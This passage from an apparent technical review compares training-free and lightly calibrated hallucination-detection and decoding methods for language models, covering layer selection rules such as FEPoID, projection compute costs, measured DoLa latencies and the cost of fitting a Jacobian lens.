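Huang counts choosing settings on labelled examples as preparation, even when the finished method has no learned parameters. Of the 44 core studies in Huang's review, 32 use existing components directly (T0) and 12 need calibration on examples (T1). DoLa is T1 because its layer range is chosen using validation data. By the same reasoning, Activation Decoding is T1 when its layer and strength are tuned.

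Using labels to choose these settings is a weak form of supervision. A choice between two layer ranges takes at most one bit of information from the labels, and a choice among 12 combinations at most 3.6 bits. A linear probe on a 4,096-entry hidden state can overfit much more easily because it has more than 4,000 weights to fit.

But someone still has to supply the labels, and a user who has them could train a probe instead. Braun and colleagues' linear probes, trained on only a few hundred labelled responses, beat their training-free score on the benchmark the labels came from. Training-free methods have a clearer advantage when no labels exist for the task and settings chosen elsewhere work well enough.

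### Why no fixed depth works everywhere

A layer number can't be copied between models with different numbers of layers, and converting it to a relative depth doesn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues found that the best relative depth for measuring residual-stream entropy varied with both the model and the dataset. One reason may be that models combine a supplied passage with stored knowledge at different depths. The logit lens's output also becomes readable at different depths in different models.

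*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) finds similar variation for trained probes, but reports that the useful layers form a continuous band. Its method, LayerMix, scores a probe at every layer by cross-validation, keeps the best few layers and averages their probes' predictions. Averaging reduces the harm from one badly chosen layer, but LayerMix needs labels to train the probes and rank the layers.

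### An automatic rule for choosing a layer

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao et al., 2026) proposes a rule for choosing a layer without labels. The rule uses intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe how a set of hidden states varies. For example, points scattered on a sheet of paper have an intrinsic dimension of 2, even if the paper is curved in three-dimensional space.

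For each answer's hidden state, the method measures the distance $r_1$ to the nearest other state and $r_2$ to the second nearest. If the intrinsic dimension is $d$, the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ follows

$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}, \qquad x \ge 1$$

The median ratio is therefore $2^{1/d}$, or 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. Fitting $d$ to the observed ratios gives one estimate per layer.

Wang and colleagues found that this estimate often peaks in the middle layers and again near the output, where the peak is usually higher. They suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second reflects details of wording. Their rule, FEPoID (First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension), selects the first peak but skips a peak if the estimate dips at the next layer and then rises steadily above that peak within a set number of layers.

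Suppose eight layers have dimension estimates of 8, 12, 11, 13, 15, 14, 10 and 18, and the rule checks the three layers after each peak. It skips the peak of 12 because the next values, 11, 13 and 15, rise above it. It keeps the peak of 15 because the next values, 14, 10 and 18, don't rise steadily, so it selects layer 5. Choosing the layer with the highest dimension would select layer 8.

To test the rule, Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network on the hidden states of each selected layer. The table gives average AUROCs on five question-answering datasets.

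| Way of choosing the layer | Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| FEPoID | 0.725 | 0.853 |
| Lowest validation loss, using labels | 0.725 | 0.846 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 |
| Output entropy, with no probe | 0.582 | 0.674 |

FEPoID did about as well as choosing the layer with labels. It took about 10 seconds for all 32 layers of the Llama model, compared with 30 seconds for training a classifier on each layer and comparing validation losses. On two summarization datasets, it beat the validation-loss rule by 0.02 for Llama and 0.06 for Mistral. But on TriviaQA with Llama, it scored 0.752, below the validation-loss rule's 0.786.

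The choice of layer is training-free here, but the detector is a trained classifier. Wang and colleagues didn't test the rule with a vocabulary projection, and it may not transfer. Their probes always worked best at intermediate layers, while Yang and colleagues found that logit-lens entropy separated TriviaQA answers best at the last layer of Llama-3 8B. A middle layer can contain evidence that a probe detects but that projecting through the output layer doesn't reveal.

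The token position at which the hidden state is read also matters. The Llama model that Wang and colleagues tested often kept writing after it had answered. For example, when asked whether two people had the same nationality, it began with "No" but concluded "yes". Reading the state at the end of the first sentence improved detection much more for Llama than for Mistral, which usually stopped after one sentence. This change needs no labels, and it also helped scores based on output probabilities.

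### How much computation a projection adds

A projection multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix, so the amount of computation depends on the size of the vocabulary. Projecting one hidden state in LLaMA-2-7B takes 32,000 × 4,096, or about 131 million, multiplications. By comparison, generating a token takes roughly one multiplication per model parameter.

| | LLaMA-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
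|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary tokens | 32,000 | 128,256 |
| Multiplications per projection | 131 million | 525 million |
| Multiplications per forward pass | 6.7 billion | 8.0 billion |
| Cost of one projection | 2% | 6.5% |
| Cost of eight projections | 16% | 52% |

DoLa with eight candidate layers therefore adds about half a forward pass for every token that Llama-3-8B generates. The attention-based rules of Sakai and colleagues could reduce this to 6.5% of a forward pass, because they can pick the contrast layer before projecting any layer onto the vocabulary. But they need the attention weights, which many fast implementations never store.

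PruneCD replaces the early projection with a second pass through part of the model. In one analysis, Yu and colleagues skipped eight of Llama-3.1 8B's 32 layers, so the second pass could increase the layers' computation by up to three-quarters. A program could avoid some of this by reusing the first pass's results from before the first skipped layer.

### Measured delays

For LLaMA-7B, Chuang and colleagues measured a much smaller delay than one would expect from the arithmetic. They generated 50 tokens for each TruthfulQA question on V100 GPUs, one question at a time.

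| | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate layers | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Calculated extra multiplications | 16% | 13% | 7% | 4% |
| Milliseconds per token, ordinary decoding | 45.4 | 77.3 | 146.7 | 321.6 |
| Milliseconds per token, DoLa | 48.0 | 83.1 | 156.7 | 324.9 |
| Measured extra time | 6% | 8% | 7% | 1% |

The gap probably arises because a GPU generating text for one user spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory. The final prediction already requires reading the unembedding matrix, and a program can apply it to several states at once, so the extra multiplications use otherwise idle computing capacity. A server that handles many requests together has less idle capacity, so its delay should be closer to the calculated figure. DoLa also used little extra memory, about 150 MB for the 7B model, which occupies 12.9 GB.

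Chen and colleagues measured larger delays on 722 questions from Natural Questions, using Llama-2 7B chat and an A800 GPU. Activation Decoding took 23.4% longer than greedy decoding and 7.3% less time than DoLa. DoLa therefore took about 33% longer than greedy decoding, compared with 6% in its developers' own test. The different hardware in the two tests may explain part of this gap, because a fixed delay per token is a larger share of the total time on a faster GPU. Differences in code and answer length may also have contributed.

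Activation Decoding calculates its entropies only once per prompt. For a 100-token prompt, LLaMA-2-7B needs 100 projections, compared with 2,000 if it repeated them at each step of a 20-token answer. The 100 projections take about as much arithmetic as generating two tokens, so they explain little of the 23.4% delay, and a more efficient program might reduce the delay.

Even the slower methods add little work compared with sampling. Checking whether ten sampled answers agree requires generating about ten times as much text, although a server can produce the samples in parallel. Huang recommends reporting the resources used for calibration separately from those used to run the method, and comparing methods at the same delay where possible.

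### Fitting and running a Jacobian lens

The J-lens requires a large one-time computation to estimate, for each layer, a matrix giving the average linear effect of the remaining layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues run one backward pass per prompt for every entry of the hidden state, and each pass yields one row of every layer's matrix. A model whose hidden state has 4,096 entries needs 4,096 passes per prompt, or about 4.1 million for the standard 1,000 prompts, though a program can run many in parallel. With 128 tokens per prompt, this takes roughly as much computation as running the model on 500 million tokens.

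The compute needed for fitting is proportional to the number of prompts, so the ten that were enough to beat the other lenses in Gurnee and colleagues' tests would take 1% as much. In an independent engineering test on GPT-2 medium, fitting the lens on 100 prompts took 40 minutes on a single L4 GPU. Compute also depends on the earliest layer of interest, since each backward pass has to reach it. Users can skip the fitting for models with published matrices.

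Once fitted, the J-lens takes little more compute to run than the logit lens. For Llama-3-8B, the extra matrix adds 17 million multiplications to the 525 million for the projection onto the vocabulary. At 16-bit precision, each layer's matrix takes up 34 MB, or about 1.1 GB for all 32 layers.

A user who only wants to compare a few candidate answers can avoid most of this work. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by the J-lens matrix in advance gives one direction per vocabulary token, so comparing "Olympia" with "Seattle" takes 8,192 multiplications per reading. The comparison shows which candidate ranks higher, but calculating a probability or an entropy requires scores for the whole vocabulary.

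### Access to the model

All of these methods need access to the model's hidden states, which most users can get only by running an open-weight model themselves. Most commercial interfaces return only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few top tokens. Users can still sample several answers or ask the model to revise a draft, but they can't project an earlier layer. Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation of TriLens, which works only on open or otherwise transparent models.

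Decoding methods such as DoLa and Activation Decoding need more control over the model than detectors do, because they change the token probabilities during generation. A detector can run on a finished answer, and a user with an open model could run the text through it again to collect the hidden states. A company can use either kind of method on its own closed models, as Anthropic did with the J-lens on Claude, but its customers can't unless the company offers it as a feature.
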